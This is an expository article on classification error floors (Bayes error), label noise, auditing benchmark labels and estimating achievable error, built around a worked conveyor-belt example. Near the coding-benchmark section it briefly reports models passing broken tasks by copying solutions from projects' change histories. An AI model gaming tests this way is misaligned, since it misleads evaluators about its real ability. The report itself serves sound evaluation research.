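# When a classifier cannot tell two classes apart: judging errors and robustness claims when the true class is unknowable

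## Why two different inputs can look the same to a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from examples that people have labeled with a class. The usual measure of a classifier is its error rate, the share of cases it puts in the wrong class. A better rule would remove some of these errors, but no rule would remove the ones that occur because things of different classes reached the classifier in the same form. An evaluator who doesn't know how many errors are unavoidable can't tell whether an error rate of 9% is poor or the best possible.

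Take a machine that sorts orange items from blue ones. A sensor above the conveyor belt turns each item into one of three readings, "clear orange", "grey" or "clear blue", and the machine receives the reading and nothing else. For 1,000 items the counts are these:

| Reading | Orange items | Blue items | Share orange | Best call | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear orange | 396 | 4 | 99% | orange | 4 |
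| Grey | 120 | 80 | 60% | orange | 80 |
| Clear blue | 4 | 396 | 1% | blue | 4 |
| All | 520 | 480 | 52% | | 88 |

Suppose the counts describe the stream exactly, with no sampling error. The obvious answer for each clear reading is wrong four times. All 200 grey items have the same reading, so a fixed rule must give them all the same answer. Calling them blue would be wrong 120 times and calling them orange would be wrong 80 times, so the best rule calls them orange and makes 88 errors in all, or 8.8%. Answering at random in proportion to the odds (orange for 60% of grey items and blue for 40%) would get about 96 grey items wrong, compared with 80 for always answering orange.

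No amount of training can bring the error rate below 88 in 1,000, however large the model. The most a machine can learn about grey items is that 60% of them are orange, and the best rule already uses that fact. Too little training can make the error rate worse. With only 25 grey examples, there is about a 15% chance that most of them are blue, and a machine that followed the majority would call grey items blue and err on 128 items in 1,000. More examples remove that risk and bring the errors back down to 88.

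### The terms, and the formula for the floor

The input is what the classifier receives, which here is the reading rather than the item. The true class is the class the item belongs to under the task's definition, even if nobody can find out what it is. The recorded label is the class written in the dataset, which may differ from the true class. The table above counts true classes, which is possible because the example is invented. Inputs are indistinguishable when they come from different true classes but give the classifier no usable evidence of the difference, such as a grey reading from an orange item and a grey reading from a blue one.

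The class probability, which statisticians call the posterior probability, is the probability that an item belongs to a class given the input. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, a paper on classifiers under deliberate attack, calculate it with Bayes' theorem. The theorem multiplies how common the class is by how often its members produce the input, then divides by how often the input occurs overall. On the conveyor belt, the probability of orange given grey is 0.52 × (120/520) ÷ 0.20 = 0.60. The class probability therefore depends on the mix of items on the belt as well as on the sensor.

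The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given distribution from the given inputs. It equals the average, over inputs, of one minus the largest class probability:

Bayes error = Σₓ P(x) × [1 − maxₖ P(k | x)]

Here P(x) is the share of cases with input x, P(k | x) is the probability of class k given that input, and the maximum is the probability of the most likely class. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The sorting example gives 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.088, the same 8.8% as counting gave.

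The bound holds for each input separately, and for any number of classes. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves it for a classifier that diagnoses which faulty algebra rule a pupil is following, where different rules can lead to the same wrong answer. The proof also covers classifiers that answer partly at random, provided the randomness carries no information about the true class. Suppose that, given a pupil's answer, three faulty rules are equally likely and there is a 10% chance that the pupil merely slipped. Each rule then has a 30% probability, so any diagnosis from that answer alone will be wrong at least 70% of the time.

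The Bayes error measures how often the best possible rule is wrong, not how many inputs are doubtful. Grey items make up 20% of the stream but contribute 8 percentage points of error. Zhang and Sun count an input as uncertain whenever its largest class probability is below 1, and by that definition all 1,000 items are uncertain, including the "clear" ones. The Bayes error also does not measure how errors are divided between the classes. The best rule misclassifies 84 of the 480 blue items (17.5%) but only 4 of the 520 orange ones (0.8%).

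For reasons like these, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) calls the error rate a poor summary when one class is much more common than another or the labels are noisy. It instead uses measures such as the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the separate classes and is about 9.1% for the best sorting rule. "BER" stands for the balanced error rate in that paper but for the Bayes error rate in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025), so two papers that report a "BER" may be reporting different quantities.

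### Where the confusion comes from

In the sorting example, every error the best rule makes comes from the sensor. Real classifiers confuse classes for several reasons, and a fix that works for one can be useless against another.

Zhang and Sun print a photograph of an animal that looks like a cat but may be a dog seen from behind. The animal has a true class, which the photographer could have learned by walking round to see its face, but the photograph doesn't show the face. Zhang and Sun trace the doubt to information lost when the picture was taken. This loss belongs to the data because it happened before any classifier received the photograph. Although the animal is definitely either a cat or a dog, the photograph can still have a class probability, which describes all the photographs that offer the same evidence. If 70 in every 100 of them show cats, then "cat" is the best answer for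 each, and it is wrong for 30. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, list cropping, another object in front, blur, low resolution and bad weather as more ordinary ways for an image to lose information the classifier needs.

Label noise, where recorded labels differ from the true class, is also a property of the data. It arises when annotators lack the expertise or incentive to look carefully, or click on the wrong box. Suppose a clerk flips 5% of the labels on the conveyor belt at random. The best rule will then disagree with about 129 of the 1,000 labels, though it is still wrong about only 88 items. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* lists mislabelled samples, along with measurement noise, among the causes of overlap between classes. That is right for an error floor measured against the recorded labels, but that floor does not limit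 mistakes about the true class, because in some of the disagreements the classifier is right and the recorded label is wrong. It seems safer to reserve the term Bayes error for the true class, and to state when a figure is based on recorded labels.

An ambiguous input is one for which well-informed people defend different labels, either because evidence is missing or because the class definition does not settle the case. The cat-or-dog photograph lacks evidence. Gala's examples of unsettled definitions come from ImageNet, a large benchmark collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades", and a sharper photograph will not help anyone choose between them. An item with orange and blue stripes would pose the same problem on the conveyor belt. A perfect sensor would detect the stripes, but somebody would still have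 to decide which bin striped items go into. Until somebody does, the item has no true class, and counting the machine's answer as an error is a convention. This flaw in the task's definition enters the data through the labels.

Missing evidence can affect more images than label noise does. Gala quotes a check in which a dermatologist reviewed 504 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a dataset of photographs of skin conditions. The dermatologist considered 3.4% of them wrongly labelled and another 19.2% only potentially diagnostic, meaning that the label was not necessarily wrong but further tests would be needed to tell. Correcting labels fixes the first group, but examining the same photographs more carefully would not settle the second.

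Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in deployment, can also cause errors, even if the sensor doesn't change. If the sensor responds to each colour exactly as before but the factory starts to receive more blue items, the best label for a grey reading can change. Once blue items make up more than about 58% of the stream, a grey reading is more likely to come from a blue item than from an orange one. At 70% blue, the Bayes error has fallen to about 7.7%, but the old rule, which still labels grey items orange, is wrong on about 12.5% of items. The old test result was correct for the old stream. The fault lies in the mismatch between test and use, not in the training or in either dataset alone. Labels can also go out of date. Gala repeats a warning from a 2015 article on human annotation that perspectives change and that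 labels made years ago may no longer be valid.

The model is at fault when it discards a difference that its input contains. If the sensor had sent a number from 0 to 100 and the machine's software had reduced it to one of three words, the machine could still have made 88 errors, but better software might avoid some of them. The machine that learned the wrong call from 25 grey examples is also at fault. The error count alone does not distinguish these cases from a loss in the sensor.

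### What another sensor changes

Errors called "unavoidable" are unavoidable only from the inputs the classifier receives, so a new measurement of the same items can reduce them. Suppose we add an ultraviolet lamp to the conveyor belt, and 120 of the 200 grey items glow under it, 110 of them orange and 10 blue. Of the 80 that stay dark, 10 are orange and 70 are blue. The best rule now classifies glowing grey items as orange and dark ones as blue. It gets 20 grey items wrong instead of 80, which lowers the Bayes error from 8.8% to 2.8%.

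In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap on a single measurement but separate completely when a second is added. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) starts with two separated classes and removes a feature, which makes them overlap. The standard terms for the two kinds of uncertainty involved are aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the data, and people usually call it irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can in principle reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither notion is absolute, since a change of context can turn one into the other.

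*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes aleatoric uncertainty as an intrinsic property of the system that neither more data nor a better model can reduce. Yet it lists incomplete information as one of the sources, and a lamp or a second photograph can supply the missing information. Gala more carefully describes the uncertainty as irreducible as long as the process that generates the data and labels stays fixed, and says that a less noisy sensor, an informative extra feature or a more meticulous annotator can lower it.

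*JUCAL* (2026) proposes, as a working rule, that collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features per sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty. The claim about features holds only on average. The paper's example is a sale that looks almost certain not to happen until one learns that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the probability closer to one half. The lamp could have the same effect on the conveyor belt. If it picks out 8 of the 400 "clear orange" items, and 4 of those 8 are blue, the chance of error for the 8 rises from 1% to 50%. The total for all 400 stays at 4 errors, because the other 392 items are now certain. An extra measurement can never raise the Bayes error, since a rule can ignore it, but it can make a trained classifier worse, because the classifier has more to learn from the same number of examples.

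Besides collecting more samples or more features, researchers can sometimes reduce uncertainty by getting data from a different source. Suppose that a technician may have reconnected the sensor with its wires crossed, so that "clear orange" now means clear blue and vice versa. The stream yields 400, 200 and 400 of the three readings either way, so a million more unlabelled readings would not show whether the wires are crossed. Sending one item of known colour from elsewhere past the sensor would very nearly settle it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) builds a general argument on cases with this structure. It argues that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one may acquire, and it distinguishes uncertainty that more samples remove from uncertainty that only a change in the data's source can remove. Before accepting a published claim that an error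 was irreducible, a reader should therefore ask what the researchers could have measured.

### A simulation with a known floor

The Bayes error of the sorting machine is easy to compute because the table lists every input. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman compute it for a more complex problem in *Overview of Supervised Learning*, the second chapter of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They scatter 200 points over a plane, 100 from each of two classes, BLUE and ORANGE, and use linear regression to draw a straight boundary between the classes. Several points land on the wrong side, and they ask whether the line is too rigid or the errors are unavoidable.

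The picture alone doesn't show whether a different boundary could avoid these errors. If each class came from a single bell-shaped cloud, a straight line would be the best possible boundary, and the overlap would cause errors on future data too. If each class came from ten tight clusters, the best boundary would be curved and in separate pieces, and a straight line would probably make errors that a more flexible method could avoid.

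They disclose how they made the data only after this. They drew ten cluster centres for BLUE at random around the point (1, 0) and ten for ORANGE around (0, 1), with a variance of 1 in each direction. They produced each observation by picking one of its class's ten centres with equal probability and adding random scatter with a variance of one fifth. Because they know this process, they know how densely each class populates every point on the plane and can calculate which class is more probable there. The line where the two classes are equally probable is the best boundary any method could find.

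They also test two ways of learning a boundary, the straight line and the nearest-neighbour method, on 10,000 new points. The nearest-neighbour method gives a point the majority class among the training points closest to it. When it uses just one neighbour, it makes no errors on the 200 training points, since each point is its own nearest neighbour. This does not beat the Bayes error, which applies to new points from the same source. The method has memorised the class of each training point, including those in the overlap, so its perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the classes are separable.

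The chapter shows the Bayes rate as a line on a chart of test errors but doesn't give its value. R Documentation's *Mixture(CLEg)*, a help page for a packaged version of the data, lists it as about 21%. On this problem, no classifier can be right on more than about 79% of new points on average. The figure is specific to these twenty centres, and drawing new ones by the same method would give a different Bayes rate.

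*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* notes that the class distributions are seldom known outside simulations, so an evaluator who wants the lowest achievable error rate has to estimate it from data. The simulation also supplied the correct class for every point, because the program chose the class before placing the point. With photographs or skin lesions, the evaluator usually has only the label somebody recorded.

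## Checking the test labels before counting errors

An error rate measures how often a classifier's answers differ from the recorded labels, so its meaning depends on how good those labels are. A wrong label can make a correct answer look like an error. It can also hide a real error when the classifier makes the same mistake as the annotator. To learn how often each happens, an evaluator audits the labels by having people label selected items from scratch and settling any disagreements. The evaluator then corrects or removes the faulty items and scores every classifier again.

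### How to run the audit

The people who relabel should see the item and the class definitions but not the model's answer, and preferably not the old label either. In the conveyor belt example, they would pick up the item itself. A clerk who used only the sensor reading and the machine's own rule would give all 1,000 items the same labels as the machine, so the machine would score 100% despite being wrong about 88 of them.

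Relabellers make mistakes too, and control items with known answers help estimate how many. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a study of wrong labels in image benchmarks, tested an annotator on such controls. The annotator was right on 86% of them. They never rejected a correct label but missed 29% of the wrong ones, so an audit by that person alone would understate the error rate.

Two people checking a label will sometimes disagree, and it is safest to fix the rule for settling disagreements before anyone knows how it affects the scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes an audit that did this for a benchmark that tests whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence. Models helped to pick the items, lexicographers reviewed them, and a rule fixed in advance turned the lexicographers' choices into new labels. The project releases a record of who inspected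 each item, what each reviewer chose and how any dispute ended, so readers can trace a changed label back to its source.

Some items will stay undecided. Guo's annotator looked at 200 images from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, and marked 60 of them unclear. Of the other 140, 10% had a wrong label. Counting all the unclear images as correctly labeled gives an error rate of 7% for the full 200, and counting them all as wrongly labeled gives 37%, so the 10% should be reported with that range. Items with several defensible labels need their own scoring rules, which "Scoring inputs that have no single right label" covers.

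If reviewers agree that an item belongs to a different class, the evaluator corrects its label. Removing an item is riskier, because it changes what the test measures. If reviewers removed all 200 grey items as troublesome, the sorting machine would make 8 errors on the remaining 800, an error rate of 1%, but grey items would still arrive on the belt. It makes sense to publish the old score, the new score and the number of items removed.

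### Which labels to recheck

Rechecking a random sample of labels gives a direct estimate of the share that are wrong. If an evaluator rechecks 400 random labels from a large test set and finds 20 wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a way to update the estimate after every check and stop once it reaches a chosen target. The paper tests this on 301,353 words and punctuation marks from news text, each tagged for whether it belongs to a name. In this dataset, 1.20% of the tags are wrong. Two versions of the method stopped after medians of 281 and 293 checks. A random sample of 281 tags would contain only three or four wrong ones, so correcting them would leave most of the dataset's errors in place.

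Auditors usually look for wrong labels in bulk by checking where models disagree with the label. Guo measured how well this works on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which people have relabelled twice. He found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the relabelling he treats as primary. That share rises to 28% among the quarter or so of images that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gets wrong, and to 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in his main group get wrong. But those images include only about 1,100 wrong labels, roughly a fifth of the total, so checking them alone would miss most of the errors.

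The same effect distorts benchmarks built from model failures. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one strong model could not classify correctly under any of 324 zoomed crops. Guo matched 5,464 of them to ImageNet photographs with a settled relabelling and found that 32% had no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts, so a low score on ImageNet-Hard partly reflects bad labels.

Confident learning is a more refined way of using disagreement between a model's predictions and the recorded labels. A model estimates class probabilities for each item without having trained on that item. From these probabilities and the recorded labels, the method estimates how often each class is recorded as each other class, and so how many labels are wrong in total. It then calculates a margin for each item, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the probability of the most likely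 other class. If it estimates that n labels are wrong, it flags the n items with the lowest margins.

Model-based selection can catch wrong labels on clear inputs, but it is weakest on the inputs the classifier cannot tell apart. In the sorting example, suppose again that a clerk has flipped 5% of the labels at random. About 24 items have a clear orange reading and the label "blue", with a margin of 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, and about 20 of these labels are wrong. Another 82 items have a grey reading and the label "blue", with a margin near −0.20, and only 6 of these labels are wrong. No ranking based on the reading can pick out those 6, because a grey item can easily be blue.

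Confident learning also fails when labels are consistently wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark of scanned litigation documents whose labels come from tags that non-specialists applied. On the test pages, confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, while human reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8%. The method caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels. A model trained on consistently wrong labels learns the mistake and assigns the wrong label a high probability. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the error rate by checking a random sample and use a model's ranking to decide which labels to repair first.

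### Why rechecking only the errors inflates a score

A developer whose model scores badly has an obvious reason to check whether some of its "errors" are really bad labels. With the clerk's flipped labels, the sorting machine disagrees with about 129 labels in 1,000. Rechecking those shows that about 84 are real mistakes and the rest are bad labels, so the score rises from 87.1% to 91.6%. The true figure is 91.2%, because the machine made about four more mistakes on items whose labels were wrong in the same way. Nobody rechecked those items because the machine and the label agreed.

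The inflation equals the share of items on which the model and the label make the same mistake. It is small here because the clerk's mistakes are unrelated to the sensor. For the clerk who labelled from the readings, it would be 8.8 points, since there would be no disagreements to recheck.

Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* shows the effect in a small simulation with 100 documents and human coders who are right 80% of the time. One simulated model actually found 77% of the relevant documents. It appeared to find 63% when scored against the humans' combined labels, and 79% after the simulation replaced the label with the truth wherever the model and humans disagreed. A single run of 100 documents is weak evidence of the size of the bias, but its direction follows from the procedure, because corrections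 of this kind can turn apparent errors into successes but can't turn apparent successes into errors.

Guo's rescoring of ImageNet-Hard gives an idea of how much correcting labels in only one direction can raise scores on real data. He first added the correct classes to the accepted answers and kept the old labels, so a model's score could rise but not fall. The accuracy of the best of his 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. He then accepted only the classes that the relabelling had found in each image, and left out images with no ImageNet class in them. On the remaining images, the same model's accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. Of its former errors, 26% were now counted as correct, while 13% of its former correct answers were now counted as errors because they named things that were not in the picture. Most of the 8-point gain had come from correcting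 in one direction only.

The cure is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well, and to scale up what it shows to all of them.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Sometimes nobody can afford to correct the labels, but a random sample has shown how many are wrong. If there are two classes, and the wrong labels fall independently of the model's mistakes, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. An answer matches its label either because both are right or because both are wrong:

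scored accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

Here a is the true accuracy and r is the share of wrong labels. For the sorting machine, a = 0.912 and r = 0.05 give a score of 0.8664 + 0.0044, or 87.1%. A perfect machine would score 95% on the same labels. If a machine scores much above that, either the labels are better than the evaluator believed or the machine is reproducing the errors in the labels.

Solving the formula for the true accuracy gives a = (scored accuracy − r) / (1 − 2r). With r = 5%, a score of 87.1% corresponds to a true accuracy of 91.2%. The result is sensitive to r. If the audit shows only that r is between 3% and 7%, the true accuracy could be anything from about 89.4% to 93.1%. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, develops a fuller version for several annotators who have different error rates and may contradict each other. It gives a range for the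 accuracy as well as a best estimate, and nobody has to decide which label is right for each item.

Independent noise matters less when comparing two models. If a fraction r of the labels is wrong, the noise multiplies the gap between the models by 1 − 2r, so a true lead of one point becomes 0.9 points when 5% of labels are wrong. The better model still comes out ahead on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, though a smaller gap takes more items to detect. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe the corresponding property for any number of classes, which they call immunity. If wrong labels are equally likely for every item and spread evenly over the other classes, the classifier with the fewest errors against the noisy labels also has the fewest against the true ones.

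Real annotators' errors are unlikely to be independent of a model's errors. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Kucer and colleagues expect wrong labels mainly where the input is ambiguous, such as a blurred image or a patient with contradictory test results. Models tend to fail on the same inputs.

### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Suppose we test two models on 10,000 items with two classes, and 95% of the labels are right. Model A does slightly better than model B on the correctly labeled items, but B gives the same wrong answer as the annotators much more often than A does on the mislabeled ones.

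| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 9,500 right labels | 8,740 (92%) | 8,645 (91%) |
| Matches with the 500 wrong labels | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) |
| Score on the recorded labels | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Answers that are truly correct | 9,140 | 8,845 |
| True accuracy | 91.4% | 88.5% |

With only two classes, a model that disagrees with a wrong label has chosen the true class, so A is correct on 400 of the last 500 items and B on 200. B's accuracy is about one point higher than A's on the recorded labels, but about three points lower on the true classes. A larger test set would not help, because the bias is the same at every size.

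A's lead on the correctly labeled examples adds 0.95 points to its total score. B cancels that lead if it matches the wrong labels 19 percentage points more often than A, since 5% of 19 points is also 0.95. This could easily happen if B had trained on labels from the same annotators and learned to repeat their mistakes. Rechecking only one model's errors can also distort the comparison. If B's developer rechecked only B's errors, B's score would rise to about 91.5% while A's stayed at 88.4%.

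### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for this effect in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged item to five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers could choose the recorded label, the model's preferred alternative, both or neither. The researchers counted an item as an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label. For two very large datasets, the workers saw only a random sample of the flagged items.

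About half of the flagged labels turned out to be errors. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). The rate for ImageNet was 5.83%. These are lower bounds because nobody had checked the unflagged labels. When experts later reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found something wrong with 16% of them, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%.

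That 20% includes many labels that were incomplete rather than false, because both labels on offer applied in more than half of the faulty unflagged images. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged to the other class. In the relabelling behind Guo's 11.1%, a label counts as correct if the object appears anywhere in the picture. The second relabelling he used gives 15.7%. All of these figures describe the same 50,000 images, and much of the difference between them comes from what each team counts as an error.

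Hurried relabellers are probably more likely to choose the model's answer when the form offers it as one of two named choices. On flagged images that both groups saw, the crowd workers accepted the model's alternative 24.7% of the time and the experts 17.7%. The crowd workers spent 5 seconds on an image and the experts 67. The experts also answered "neither" more often, perhaps because they knew of a better class that was not on offer.

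Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but the ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a new label. On those images, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images. When the share of correctable labels reached 9%, up from the actual 2.9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50.

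They suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly, but they don't settle the cause. Their selection of images may explain part of the reversal. They used ResNet-50 both to flag ImageNet labels and to propose alternatives, so the 1,428 images are those where ResNet-50's proposed label proved correct. ResNet-50 rose to second place on these images, and similar models probably benefited too. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible on real data, but the exact ranks should be treated with caution.

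### What audits found in 2025 and 2026

Language-model benchmarks have answer keys instead of class labels, and the keys can be wrong in the same ways. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2025 estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, contain errors. Accounting for these errors can change how models rank in the worst-affected subjects. The Jais developers audited 15 benchmark sets they chose themselves and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in a medical one. To save money, they reviewed only items that at least one of their strongest baseline models had failed, and they acknowledge that this misses any faulty item that all of those models passed.

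In coding benchmarks, automatic tests decide whether a model's program is correct, so a faulty test acts as a wrong label. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having professional developers screen the tasks, but abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original human fix for some tasks, which suggests that the models had been trained on them.

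OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then ran the task descriptions, the models' attempts and the records of failures through a pipeline that flagged likely flaws, and judged about 30% of the tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

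If 30% of the public tasks are broken, a pass rate of 80.3% means that models passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some may have been solvable despite their flaws. Models may have passed others by copying. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Broken tasks can therefore lower or raise a score, depending on whether a model can get the expected answer some other way.

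Such repairs have become common. In 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line work, revised 28 of its 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1. In June of that year, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A revised task may not have had a wrong answer, so Terminal-Bench's 28 in 89 is not directly comparable with the error rates for ImageNet. Even so, scores on the old and new versions of a benchmark come from different tests.

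### More labels per item, or more items?

When comparing the accuracy of two classifiers on a two-class problem, an evaluator with money for 3,000 labels usually does better to label 3,000 items once than to label 1,000 items three times and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Don't Label Twice*. Many benchmark builders choose the second plan, which gives cleaner labels.

For example, suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, so a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Under the 1 − 2r rule, single labels shrink the true gap between the classifiers to 0.6 of its size and majority labels shrink it to 0.79, so voting makes the measured gap 1.32 times as large. But collecting three labels per item leaves a third as many items, which increases chance fluctuations in the measured gap by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The evaluator therefore loses more from having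 fewer items than they gain from cleaner labels. The gain from three labels can never exceed 1.5, however poor the annotators, so single labels are always better in this comparison.

Comparing gaps and fluctuations only suggests the result, and proving it requires a more exact theorem about rare events. The result holds for any odd number of labels per item, provided the budget is large enough. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it also holds for small budgets, and a computer search over almost five billion combinations of settings found no convincing counterexample.

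The theorem assumes that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. The example of models A and B above violates this assumption. With one label per item, a larger test would only make the wrong choice more likely. Majority voting could restore A's lead if most annotators would label each item correctly and the wrong labels were individual slips. If most annotators make the same mistake, voting will keep the wrong label. The second assumption concerns how much label accuracy varies from item to item. If it varies much more where only the worse classifier is right, voting improves those labels less, which can favour the better classifier.

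The advice also changes if items are expensive. A new photograph may cost almost nothing, but a new patient scan may cost far more than a label. By the same rough calculation, with annotators who are right 80% of the time, three labels per item are better value once an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. The theorem also applies to choosing between classifiers, not to measuring the accuracy of one. Testing two sorting machines against single labels with 5% errors will rank them correctly on average, but a machine that is right 91.2% of the time will still score 87.1%.

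Dorner and Hardt leave open problems with more than two classes and adaptive schemes, such as asking for a third label only when the first two differ. They recommend collecting several labels for a small sample before building the full test set, because disagreement can reveal unclear instructions or annotators who lack the expertise for some items.

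## Estimating the lowest error any classifier could reach

Checked labels give an evaluator a trustworthy error rate, but they don't show how much of the error is avoidable. To find that out, the evaluator has to estimate the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach with the same inputs. The sorting machine that learned to call grey items blue gets 12.8% of items wrong, and the Bayes error is 8.8%, so better modelling could remove at most 4 percentage points. A second machine with an error rate of 9% has almost nothing left to gain from modelling, so its owner should try to improve the sensor instead.

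Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that the Bayes error measures only how much the classes overlap, so a model whose error is well above it may need more data rather than a better design.

Nobody has a full table of counts for photographs or patients, so every method of estimating the lowest possible error has to replace that table with an assumption.

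### Bounds from nearest neighbours

With unlimited training data, the training item most similar to a new one has practically the same input. A classifier that copies the class of this nearest neighbour errs whenever the two items belong to different classes. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) describes the limiting error as the chance that two labels drawn independently for one input disagree. For a clear reading, this chance is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. For a grey reading, it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The average over the whole belt is 11.2%.

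Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that this limiting error is at most twice the Bayes error. It also can't be lower than the Bayes error, since no classifier's can. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, use a sharper form of the result. If R is the limiting error and C the number of classes, then

Bayes error ≥ R / (1 + √(1 − C × R / (C − 1)))

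With R = 11.2% and two classes, the floor must lie between 5.9% and 11.2%. The true value is 8.8%.

The range is wide because the same nearest-neighbour error can arise whether uncertainty is spread across all items or concentrated in some of them. If every item on the belt had a 5.9% chance of belonging to the less likely class, the nearest-neighbour error would be 11.2% and the lowest possible error 5.9%. If 22.4% of items were equally likely to belong to either class and the rest were certain, both errors would be 11.2%.

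The bounds hold only in the limit of unlimited data. This hardly matters on the belt, because there are only three possible readings and a neighbour with the same reading is always available. But a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the closest of 50,000 training photographs may show something else. The measured error is then likely to be well above its limit, and a lower bound calculated from it can exceed the lowest achievable error. The number of examples needed to extrapolate to unlimited data grows exponentially with the number of measurements per example, as Renggli and colleagues point out.

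The usual remedy is to compare photographs using features from a network trained on other images, which place similar objects closer together. But using these features can discard information and so raise the lowest achievable error. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* gives guidelines on how many samples an estimate needs for a given number of features.

### Averaging soft labels

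A soft label attaches a probability for each class to one input. If the soft labels are accurate and there are two classes, the floor is simply the average of the smaller probability. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, propose this as an estimator:

estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × Σᵢ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

Here n is the number of items and cᵢ is the probability that item i is orange. This is the formula for the Bayes error with the average taken over a sample, so accurate soft labels for the whole belt give the same 8.8%.

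The calculation uses neither the inputs nor a trained model, so the number of pixels doesn't matter. A hospital could run it on its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any patient records. With 10,000 accurate soft labels, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the lowest possible error at least 95% of the time.

Accurate soft labels are hard to obtain. In simulations, Ishida and colleagues found that using a classifier's own probabilities instead usually underestimates the lowest achievable error, because networks trained on ordinary labels tend to be overconfident. They therefore ask many people to label each item and use the share who choose each class as the soft label.

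### Why a few annotators make the floor look too low

Suppose three people vote on each grey item, and each says "orange" with probability 0.6. The vote is unanimous 28% of the time, which makes the minority share zero. Otherwise, it splits two to one and the minority share is a third. The average minority share is therefore 0.72 × 1/3, or 24%, when the correct figure is 40%. For the whole belt, the estimated floor is 5.6% instead of 8.8%. Collecting more votes per item would reduce this underestimate, but collecting three votes on each of a million more items would not. The average minority share of a grey item is always zero with one vote per item and 39.5% with 50.

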